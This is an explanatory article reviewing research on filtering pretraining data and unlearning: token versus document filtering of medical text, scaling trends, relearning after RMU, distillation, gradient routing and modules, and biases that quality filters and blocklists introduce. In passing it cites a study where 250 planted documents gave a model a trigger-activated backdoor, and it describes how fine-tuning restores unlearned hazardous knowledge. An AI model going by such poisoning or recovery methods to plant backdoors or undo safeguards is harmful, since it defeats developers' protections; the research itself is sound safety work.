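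Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to label each token in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Marking millions of words by hand would have been impractical, so they got the training labels from another language model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They selected 600 features that respond to medical text and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". A small model trained on these labels scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed tokens and false alarms.

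They tried two ways of filtering the tokens it marked. Take the sentence "My grandmother, who took warfarin for a blood clot, taught me to bake." With loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its predictions of the medical words. The model may still learn something about warfarin by using the word to predict what follows. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never reads it, but this leaves gaps in the text.

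### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the compute slowdown caused by filtering. This is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

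These factors are easier to picture as model sizes. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as a model with roughly 22 million parameters trained on unfiltered text. With document filtering, it did about as well as a 330-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text.

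The filtered models were also much worse at answering medical questions. They scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models answered health questions in their own words, another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct less than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One token-filtered model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering did less damage on these questions.

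Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. Any filter that removes more medical text will also remove more biology, so Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering across a range of settings, deleting between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced medical performance by the same amount, token filtering consistently reduced biology performance less.

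### Refusing questions and resisting further training

Filtering out toxic text had made some models harder to control. To check for a similar problem, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalized poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

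The researchers suggest that a token-filtered model can easily refuse a whole subject because it only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar. Toxic language is different because its words also occur in harmless contexts. The researchers also confirmed a limit that follows from this explanation. Small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about one branch of medicine and refuse another would probably find this harder after filtering.

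As in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering was harder to undo with further training than unlearning was. The researchers compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. RMU at first made the model far worse at predicting medical text than filtering did, but the effect wore off within a few training steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as much and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much.

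### How much harm do wrong labels do?

Rathi and Radford tested a less accurate filter by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels, so some medical tokens stayed in training and some harmless ones dropped out. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the first few percentage points of added error greatly reduced the compute slowdown, and further errors made less difference. Before they added any errors, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so a better one might have produced a larger slowdown.

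Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern with a language. They trained small models on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models became better at predicting Spanish when the filter missed even a small share of it. This would be expected if the first examples teach the most common words and patterns and later ones add less. But even a 1% miss rate left about 7 million Spanish tokens in the corpus, so the result doesn't show that a handful of documents is enough to have this effect. Shilov and colleagues then developed a training method that tolerates missed labels better than filtering does.

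Rathi and Radford's main experiment suggests that the text a filter misses is far from enough to teach a model medicine. Their largest model trained on roughly 36 billion tokens, and the figures for their document filter imply that well over 5% of these were medical. If the token classifier missed 1% of the medical tokens, the model still trained on at least 18 million of them. That is more than 40 times the amount of text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, yet the model scored near chance on medical exams. The missed tokens were often isolated words surrounded by placeholders, which probably taught the model less than whole documents would have.

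A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove anything that looks even slightly suspicious. Suppose a strict setting removes 99.9% of the unwanted text and 30% of everything else. A large enough model can still learn most of what it needs from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, stricter settings gave a better combination of weak medical ability and strong general ability, but at any given size they also made models worse at everything else.

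Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly less well than those trained on labels for individual tokens. A large token classifier could also learn from a weaker one's imperfect labels and become more accurate than it, which a document classifier could not. This would help with dangerous subjects, where expert labels are scarce.

Starting late weakens filtering much more. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective, as measured by the compute slowdown. A developer who filters only the last part of the corpus to save money therefore can't expect nearly the same result.

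### Does filtering work better or worse on larger models?

In both the medical and protein experiments, filtering affected larger models more, because they would have learned more from the removed material. Maiwald and colleagues cite Roland and colleagues, who found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Part of the trend may come from how researchers measure it. Large models need more extra compute than small ones to lower their loss by the same amount, so the compute slowdown would grow with model size even if filtering raised the loss by the same amount in every model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions. Document filtering raised this loss by 1.39 in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest, so its effect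 did not grow. The effect of token filtering grew from 2.39 to 2.61 across the first three sizes and reached 3.04 in the largest model. The last increase is hard to interpret because they also filtered 20% of tokens for that model, up from 15%.

The opposing argument is that larger models learn from fewer examples, so they should learn more from the same leftovers. Shilov and colleagues infer from the results on planted documents that classifiers will need to become more accurate as models grow. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that the trend could be U-shaped. As models grew, filtered models would at first fall further behind unfiltered ones in the unwanted subject, then catch up once they were large enough to learn from the few examples the filter missed. They add that a capable model might learn from examples it finds with a search tool.

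A U-shape could appear even if learning depends on a fact's share of the training data rather than the number of times it appears. In Gu and colleagues' measurements, a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. A filter with 98% recall makes a fact 50 times as rare on average. By the same relationship, a model about 30 times as large could still learn it.

| Recall of the filter | How many times rarer a fact becomes | How many times larger a model must be to learn it |
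|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 |
| 98% | 50 | 30 |
| 99% | 100 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 400 |

If a model needs at least 1 billion parameters to learn a fact from an unfiltered corpus, a filter that removes 98% of the material about that fact raises the minimum to 30 billion. The filter only makes a difference between those sizes, because smaller models can't learn the fact anyway and larger ones learn it despite the filter. If the number of examples matters as well, the filter would fail at a smaller size, because larger models usually train on larger corpora, which contain more examples that the filter missed. The exact sizes are speculative, since the formula comes from artificial biographies and much smaller models.

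The experiments so far can't rule this out. Rathi and Radford's largest model was only 30 times the size of their smallest. The protein study covered a wider range, but its filters relied on species labels and probably left very few viral proteins, so it mainly tested what models can infer from related data. The largest open models have several hundred times as many parameters as any model in these experiments.

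Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. They cite one test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a family that includes a model with about 120 billion parameters. Filtering may fail at that size, or the filter may have been poor. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes such results hard to compare.

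To settle the question, researchers would have to vary model size, corpus size and the amount of leftover material separately. An invented programming language would be a suitable subject because it would be harmless, none of it would already be on the web, and a computer could grade the answers. It would also include both arbitrary facts, such as command names, and procedures that a model could carry over from other languages.

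At each model size, some models would train on all the documents about the language and some on none. Others would get a fixed number, such as 100, 1,000 or 10,000, or a fixed share, such as 2%. The largest models would need at least 100 billion parameters. Training one from scratch would take about 3,000 times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest model, but researchers could avoid most of that compute by adding the documents while continuing to train an existing model. Souly and colleagues used this method to teach a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the outcome again depended on the number of examples.

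If models of one size did equally well with 1,000 documents in a small corpus and in a large one, the number of documents would matter rather than their share of the corpus, and filters would have to catch a larger share of them as corpora grow. If the largest models did almost as well with 2% of the documents as with all of them, while smaller ones did not, the U-shape would be real. If the largest models could use much of the language without having trained on any of the documents, better recall alone could not stop them from acquiring that ability.

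## Can rare knowledge be removed after it has been learned?

Unlike filtering a corpus, unlearning lets developers decide after training what a model shouldn't know. They might try it because a filter missed something, they recognized a danger late, or somebody asked them to delete private details.

The ideal result is the model that the same training would have produced without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so most methods use a short round of further training on two sets of examples. The forget set represents the forget domain, the area in which developers want the model to be weak. The retain set represents the retain domain, which is everything else. Training then minimizes

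total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model does worse on the forget set, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, the forget loss is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the correct text less probable. In refusal training, the model learns to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget domain.

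### How RMU works

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes a model's internal activity instead of its output. The makers of the WMDP tests introduced it with those tests in 2024. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. As Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, it has these parts:

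1. Choose certain layers and a random direction, which is a list of random numbers as long as the activity at those layers.
2. Run forget text through the model and adjust the parameters so that the activity moves towards the random direction.
3. Run retain text through the model and adjust the parameters so that the activity stays close to the original model's.

Training does the last two together by minimizing the sum of two squared distances:

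loss = (distance from random direction on forget text)² + (distance from original activity on retain text)²

When the model then processes text about a virus, its later layers receive something close to noise and can't produce a sensible answer. But the method doesn't find where the model stores its facts about viruses, so much of that knowledge may still be there.

### Common facts are harder to unlearn

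Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, 2025) tested whether how often a fact appears in pretraining affects how well unlearning works. They trained four small models with GPT-2's design (20 million to 210 million parameters) on biographies of 10,000 invented people, and made one group's biographies appear ten times as often as the others. The models also trained on questions about half of the people. After training, they scored about 80% on questions about the other half, regardless of how often those people's biographies had appeared.

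The researchers then had the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent or the less frequent group. To test the result, they asked the questions again and had the models complete sentences from the biographies. In the smallest model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on questions about people's employers below 20% for both groups. But the model could still complete many of the biography sentences, with accuracy about 20 points higher for the frequent group. This difference appeared at every model size, and also with SimNPO, another method that makes the unwanted answers less probable.

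Refusal training was the exception, with accuracy on the biographies staying at 98% or above for both groups, so the models had learned to say "I don't know" but had forgotten almost nothing. With the other methods, the gap between the two kinds of test was wider in larger models. Testing with questions alone would therefore overstate forgetting, and by the most in the largest models.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts and the open model OLMo-7B. They measured a fact's frequency by counting how often its two names, such as a country and its capital, appear within 200 tokens of each other in OLMo's corpus.

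| Facts | Median count, rarer group | Median count, more common group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Assorted facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |

The model lost more of the rarer facts for the same damage to its general abilities. It could often still answer reworded questions about the common ones, and when it couldn't, it still identified the correct answer as true at least 99% of the time. Krishnan and colleagues varied only how often the invented biographies appeared, which rules out other explanations that could apply to real facts. Beijing, for example, may be harder to forget than Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba, because so much else in the corpus concerns China.

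However, almost none of these facts are rare by the standards of a web corpus. Even the less frequent biographies appeared at least 100 times, because the models made 100 passes over the data. These experiments compare fairly common facts with very common ones, so they provide little evidence about facts that appear in only a handful of documents, which models like BLOOM mostly failed to learn.

### Later tests of popular and obscure subjects

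Later studies partly support this finding. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) used two sets of unlearning examples that covered the same papers in different wording. When a model unlearned claims from little-cited papers in one wording, it tended to lose them in the other wording too. With highly cited papers, the model more often forgot the claims only in the wording used for unlearning. Citations are only a rough measure of how often a claim appears in a corpus, but the result suggests that a few unlearning examples may be enough to remove an obscure claim but not a famous one.

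Connections between facts complicate removal. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested four models with 2.7 billion to 13 billion parameters on questions about Harry Potter and US senators. They scored each question by how many people, places and events it names and how closely these are linked to the main figures. Before unlearning, models tended to answer higher-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Unlearning by training the models to give generic continuations weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers, made them negative (−0.14 to −0.25), meaning that models then tended to answer higher-scoring questions correctly less often.

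Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent repeatedly damages those parameters. This needn't contradict Krishnan and colleagues, whose invented biographies had almost no connections to one another. Adding a name to a question also raises its score, so the score depends on the question's wording as much as on the fact behind it. Some of the effect may come from how many clues a question contains.

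Models may also keep knowledge that questions about a named person don't reveal. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) described people without naming them and asked models to pick out another fact about each one. After unlearning, a model that reasons before answering still named popular people in its reasoning more than 74% of the time. It never named obscure people but still chose the right fact about them 60 to 90% of the time.

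The result for obscure people is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model can sometimes match two facts that typically go together without identifying the person they describe. The unlearning also hurt performance beyond its targets. In one set of tests, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 100% to 58–69% on the people targeted for unlearning, but it also fell to 74–77% on a control set, so only 5 to 18 points of the loss were specific to the targets.

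Many tests of unlearning teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them, which avoids the problem of not knowing how often a fact appeared in the training data. This probably makes unlearning look easier than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that process pictures and text. Knowledge added by fine-tuning was lost much faster during unlearning than knowledge from pretraining.

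### Hidden or removed?

A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Lee and colleagues showed that you can't tell which from the model's behaviour, even when it matches that of a model that never learned the knowledge. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model.

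Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had now forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only model. They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to copy the English-only model's predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models had behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must have come from what was left in the bilingual model's parameters. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

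A little further training often brings unlearned knowledge back. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Deeb and Roger as evidence that unlearning often leaves the information in a model's parameters, where fine-tuning can recover it. The training doesn't have to be about the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid unlearning. Storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, which companies do to save memory, can also reactivate unlearned knowledge, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

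Recent models have the same weakness. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. Its score on the hazardous biology questions of WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, slightly less than a model would get by always choosing the longest answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the score rose back to 78.3%.

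A model's score straight after unlearning is a worse measure of removal than the amount of further training needed to bring the capability back to the level of an unfiltered model. No method can prevent recovery, since anyone with the right text can teach a model a subject it has never encountered. At best, the model will have to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

### Copying the outputs into a fresh model

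Lee and colleagues' third model suggests that distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's predictions, could be a remedy. If a model with random parameters is distilled from one that has undergone unlearning, it copies that model's behaviour but not its hidden knowledge, because the predictions no longer reflect that knowledge.

The researchers applied RMU and two other unlearning methods, then distilled the unlearned models by training new models to match their predictions. The new models relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases about as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data. Developers don't have to filter the text they use for distillation, because the new model learns to match the unlearned model's uninformative predictions for Korean sentences instead of the words that actually come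 next. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The copy can only be as good as the model it learns from. In the arithmetic test, a model treated with RMU scored 62% on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to retain, and 6.8% on the unwanted skills of multiplication and division. With MaxEnt, a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible on unwanted text, the scores were 80% and 1.3%, and the results after distillation were also better. Similarly, if a model can still recall a common fact when asked in certain ways after unlearning, distillation will probably pass that fact on to the copy.

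The main drawback is the cost of training another model from scratch. Lee and colleagues reduced it by damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it, instead of starting with random parameters:

damaged parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

Here α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. (This α is unrelated to the one in the unlearning loss.) The damaged model then learns to match the unlearned model's predictions until it regains nearly all of its performance on the retain domain. Higher values of α made the removal more durable but required more training. At the strongest settings, the removal was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the compute.

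Those figures come from small models in which the unwanted material was a large, distinct part of the training data, making up half of the data in the language experiment. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they trained too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Testing this would require a much longer training run.

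### Reserving part of the model for unwanted knowledge

Developers can also plan for removal before training begins. In gradient routing, they set aside part of a model for the domain they want to remove, direct the gradients (the parameter changes computed from each training example) for that domain into that part, and delete that part after training. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM) because data filters inevitably miss some documents.

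Each layer of a typical language model has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a network of units that process each token separately. In their test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 units in every layer for Spanish. Training then depended on how a text was labelled:

| Label | What training does | Parameters that change |
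|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | Uses the whole model, but cancels changes to the general parameters | Reserved |
| Retain domain | Switches off the reserved parameters | General |
| None | Trains normally | Both |

The first mask cancels changes to the general parameters, which forces the model to store what it learns from labelled Spanish text in the reserved parameters. The second mask switches off the reserved parameters so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

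In practice, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes the reserved parameters, which have already specialized in the language, an effect researchers call absorption. The text could still teach the general parameters some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues confirmed absorption by measuring how strongly each kind of unlabelled text acted to change each part of the model.

The researchers also measured leakage, the share of the missed text that still affects the model after the reserved part is deleted. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from everything the filter misses.

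Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, leakage was between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. If this trend continued, larger models would be less affected by a fixed rate of labelling errors, but they may need more accurate filters. However, the range of sizes is narrow, and two languages are much easier to tell apart than, say, vaccine research and weapons research.

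### Recovery costs for biology

In a second, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

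The SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, although it had trained on articles about medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. It was also slightly worse on other subjects. SGTM needed about 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

The researchers then trained each model on biology until it matched an unfiltered model. The corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, which puts the recovery costs in proportion:

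| Method | Biology tokens needed | Compared with the biology in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on an ordinary model | 13 million | 10% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 67% |

The RMU model recovered after retraining on a small fraction of the original material, while the other models had to relearn most of the subject. Rathi and Radford got a similar result when they compared filtering with RMU. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may not mean much, because the SGTM model was weaker overall and had more to relearn. In the later stages of retraining, it recovered at a similar rate to a weakly filtered model with the same general ability.

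### Add-on modules for four subjects

Some users have good reasons to want dangerous knowledge. A vaccine researcher may need a model that understands viruses, even though the public version shouldn't have that knowledge. With filtering, a developer would have to train a separate model for every combination of subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, GRAM, that produces all of the combinations in one training run.

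GRAM starts with an ordinary model, called the core, and adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both process it. Training always changes the module but changes the core only some of the time. On general text, training changes the core, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the core works well with or without it. Developers can later switch any module on or off, so four modules give 16 possible versions of the model.

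The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each subject made up about one token in 400, much less than the biology in Shilov and colleagues' test. With complete labels, GRAM weakened the switched-off subjects about as much as filtering did and preserved the others about as well. Training five filtered models for the same comparison took five times the compute.

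A simpler method did equally well in this test. It trains a model without the restricted subjects and then adds a small set of extra parameters for each subject. But its performance dropped when the researchers switched on several sets at once, while GRAM's modules could be combined freely.

GRAM's clearest advantage came when only half of the training data had labels. Roland and colleagues measured performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict text on a subject as well as the model being tested. A lower ratio on a switched-off subject means more thorough removal. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, while filtering and the simpler method both had 0.85 because they treated unlabelled virology as general text. Absorption would explain GRAM's lower ratio. Still, 0.60 is far from zero, presumably because much of a scientific paper is predictable from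 general English.

As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, their performance on switched-off subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's, as it did with filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on a subject mainly by getting better at language in general, while larger ones also learn more of its specific content. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and at the largest size GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with its module on, which they attribute to their training settings. Their recovery test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they acknowledge that someone with far more text could restore part of the knowledge.

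### Removing a single article

Modules for whole subjects don't help with a request to delete one document. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia so that they could remove any of its roughly 6 million articles separately. In each layer, 500 units are always active and 8,000 others form a shared pool. Every article gets its own random selection of 100 units from the pool, and the model uses only those pool units when it processes the article. The selections overlap, so each unit in the pool serves about one article in 80. Removing an article means never using its selection again.

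The method sorts facts by rarity without anyone labelling them. If a fact appears in only one article, training on every other article keeps overwriting it in the always-active units. The units selected for that article are overwritten much less, because few other articles use them. They learn the fact first, and storing it in the always-active units as well would then improve predictions little. If many articles state the same fact, the always-active units are trained on it often enough to keep it.

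When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's selection with that of the most similar article, the model mostly lost the facts found only in the first article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article, and the replacement caused no measurable loss on four general tests. Gradient ascent and a related method damaged the model's knowledge of facts in similar articles about as quickly as its knowledge of those in the target article.

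This is the most direct evidence that rare knowledge can be removed cleanly, at least when developers prepare for it. It also means that removing one article does little to remove a dangerous fact that appears in several. Developers would have to group those articles as a single source before training, and Ghosal and colleagues don't yet have a way to handle removal requests that don't match the original groups.

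### What remains untested at frontier size

Most of this research uses models far smaller than the largest open models, which have about 3 trillion parameters. The 2025 survey found that unlearning experiments were largely limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested models with up to 254 million parameters, Ghosal and colleagues up to 1 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion.

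The work on Qwen3.5 comes closest. That model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks. Jin and colleagues added new experts to the finished model, moved hazardous knowledge into them through further training, and deleted them. They then used a light round of RMU on the hazardous knowledge that remained. The score on WMDP-Bio fell to 32.4%. Fine-tuning raised it only to 42.8%, while the same fine-tuning brought the RMU model back to 78.3%. But the researchers put the added experts back for that fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The comparison therefore shows how a developer could keep training a model safely, but it doesn't measure how much training an outsider would need to recover the knowledge from the released version.

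It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the rest of a commercial model's training. Roland and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues leave open the effect of later training the model to follow instructions, which could spread knowledge out of the removable part. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues measured their results mainly by loss, so they don't know how much their methods would reduce a model's success at complete tasks. They also expect difficulty where harmful and useful abilities overlap.

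For rare knowledge, the largest gap is in the amount of labelled text. Absorption requires enough labelled examples for part of the model to specialize. In Roland and colleagues' test with partial labels, each subject had about 40 million tokens, about half of them labelled. The 250 planted documents that gave Souly and colleagues' models a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens. Ghosal and colleagues separated single articles, which are much shorter still, but every article had a label. None of these experiments tested whether part of a model that had specialized in so little text would absorb unlabelled documents.

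## What does ordinary cleaning of a corpus remove by accident?

The filters discussed so far mostly target dangerous subjects, but developers also clean their corpora to remove spam, garbled text, pornography, insults and repeated pages. The usual tools score a document on surface features, such as its vocabulary or its resemblance to an encyclopedia. Unusual text often scores badly, so cleaning can unintentionally remove rare examples.

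### Blocklists and dialects

Blocklists are crude filters that can delete harmless pages along with obscene ones. C4's creators deleted every page containing any word from a public list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. This cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted documents into clusters and found only 31% in largely sexual ones. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics, and some of the deleted pages discussed same-sex marriage.

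The list also removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white speakers. A single listed word is enough to delete a page, and a word that is offensive in one community can be ordinary in another.

Those percentages depend on software that estimates a document's dialect and often gets it wrong. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had native speakers check C4 texts that the same software had labelled African American English. Even in the best group, fewer than half had recognizable features of the dialect. Many were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% figure is therefore partly based on pages that the software mislabelled.

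### What quality classifiers and perplexity filters rank low

Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from random web pages, then keep the pages it rates as most like the trusted sources. Useful text can score low because it was written for a different purpose than those sources. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that a widely used quality classifier gave low scores to medical papers, other academic writing and code.

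Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. By their automatic count, African American English makes up 0.18% of the lightly filtered corpus RedPajama-v2 but only 0.0009% of the more strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text.

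Perplexity filters remove text to which a reference model assigns low probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) used a similar but simpler method to catch badly scanned documents, deleting those whose words were extremely improbable according to a table of word frequencies. In such a table, a word that occurs once in a thousand words of ordinary text has a loss of 6.9, and one that occurs once in ten million has a loss of 16.1. The rarer word could be a scanning error or the name of a village, and the filter treats both the same way. A strict threshold would therefore remove pages full of rare names along with the badly scanned ones.

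*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scored Somali pages by how many of their five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia, and it acknowledges that this method gives lower rankings to news containing many Somali names.

Standard tests may not reveal the damage from filtering. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered corpora. A quality filter that removed 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5% on average, and by more than 6% on biomedical and academic questions, even though the filter tends to give such text low scores. Performance on questions about books fell by 2.2%, and by 6.7% when a stricter filter removed 54% of the corpus. A developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement in both cases. These tests don't measure knowledge of rare facts separately, and models this small would probably have learned few of them.

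### Who disappears along with harmful text?

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted how many mentions of people listed in Wikidata each filter removed, by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonized countries and some minorities in Western ones. These are four of the seven filters:

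| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Each of the five filters aimed at harmful text removed a larger share of mentions for one of the two groups of women than for any other group. This is partly intended, since among Western women, these filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors. The quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men more. The study covers only people notable enough for Wikidata, so it doesn't show what happens to mentions of obscure people.

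Quality filtering also increased the share of harmful sentences in the text. The Reddit-based classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that quality filtering made models produce more toxic text. Books, for example, score high on quality but contain plenty of profanity and sex.

### Restoring the balance in DALL·E 2

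OpenAI had the same problem with its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and partly fixed it. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data. It chose to delete too much rather than too little, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of them harmless.

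The model trained on the filtered images produced almost only men when asked for "a ceo", while the unfiltered model had produced some women. This happened because the filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves might be biased.

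Its remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats. Counting the loss on each dog picture twice restores the balance.

To do this without listing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight of each image was

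weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, which picks up only broad categories that the filter has made rarer, because a strong one could have learned the filter's exact rule. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values.

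By the same arithmetic, documents in African American English in C4 would need about 1.6 times the weight of those in white-aligned English to make up for the blocklist. But weighting only repeats the documents that are left, so it can't restore a fact whose only document was deleted. A better filter can keep that document in the corpus. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that less selective filters enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

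### Duplicates that differ in one detail

Removing exact copies mostly affects common material, which can increase the share of rare material in a corpus. Near-duplicates are riskier to remove, because the small differences between them may be what is rare. OpenAI found that DALL·E 2's training data included pictures of the same clock showing one o'clock, two o'clock and so on. Keeping only one picture from each group would discard examples that could teach a model to tell the time.

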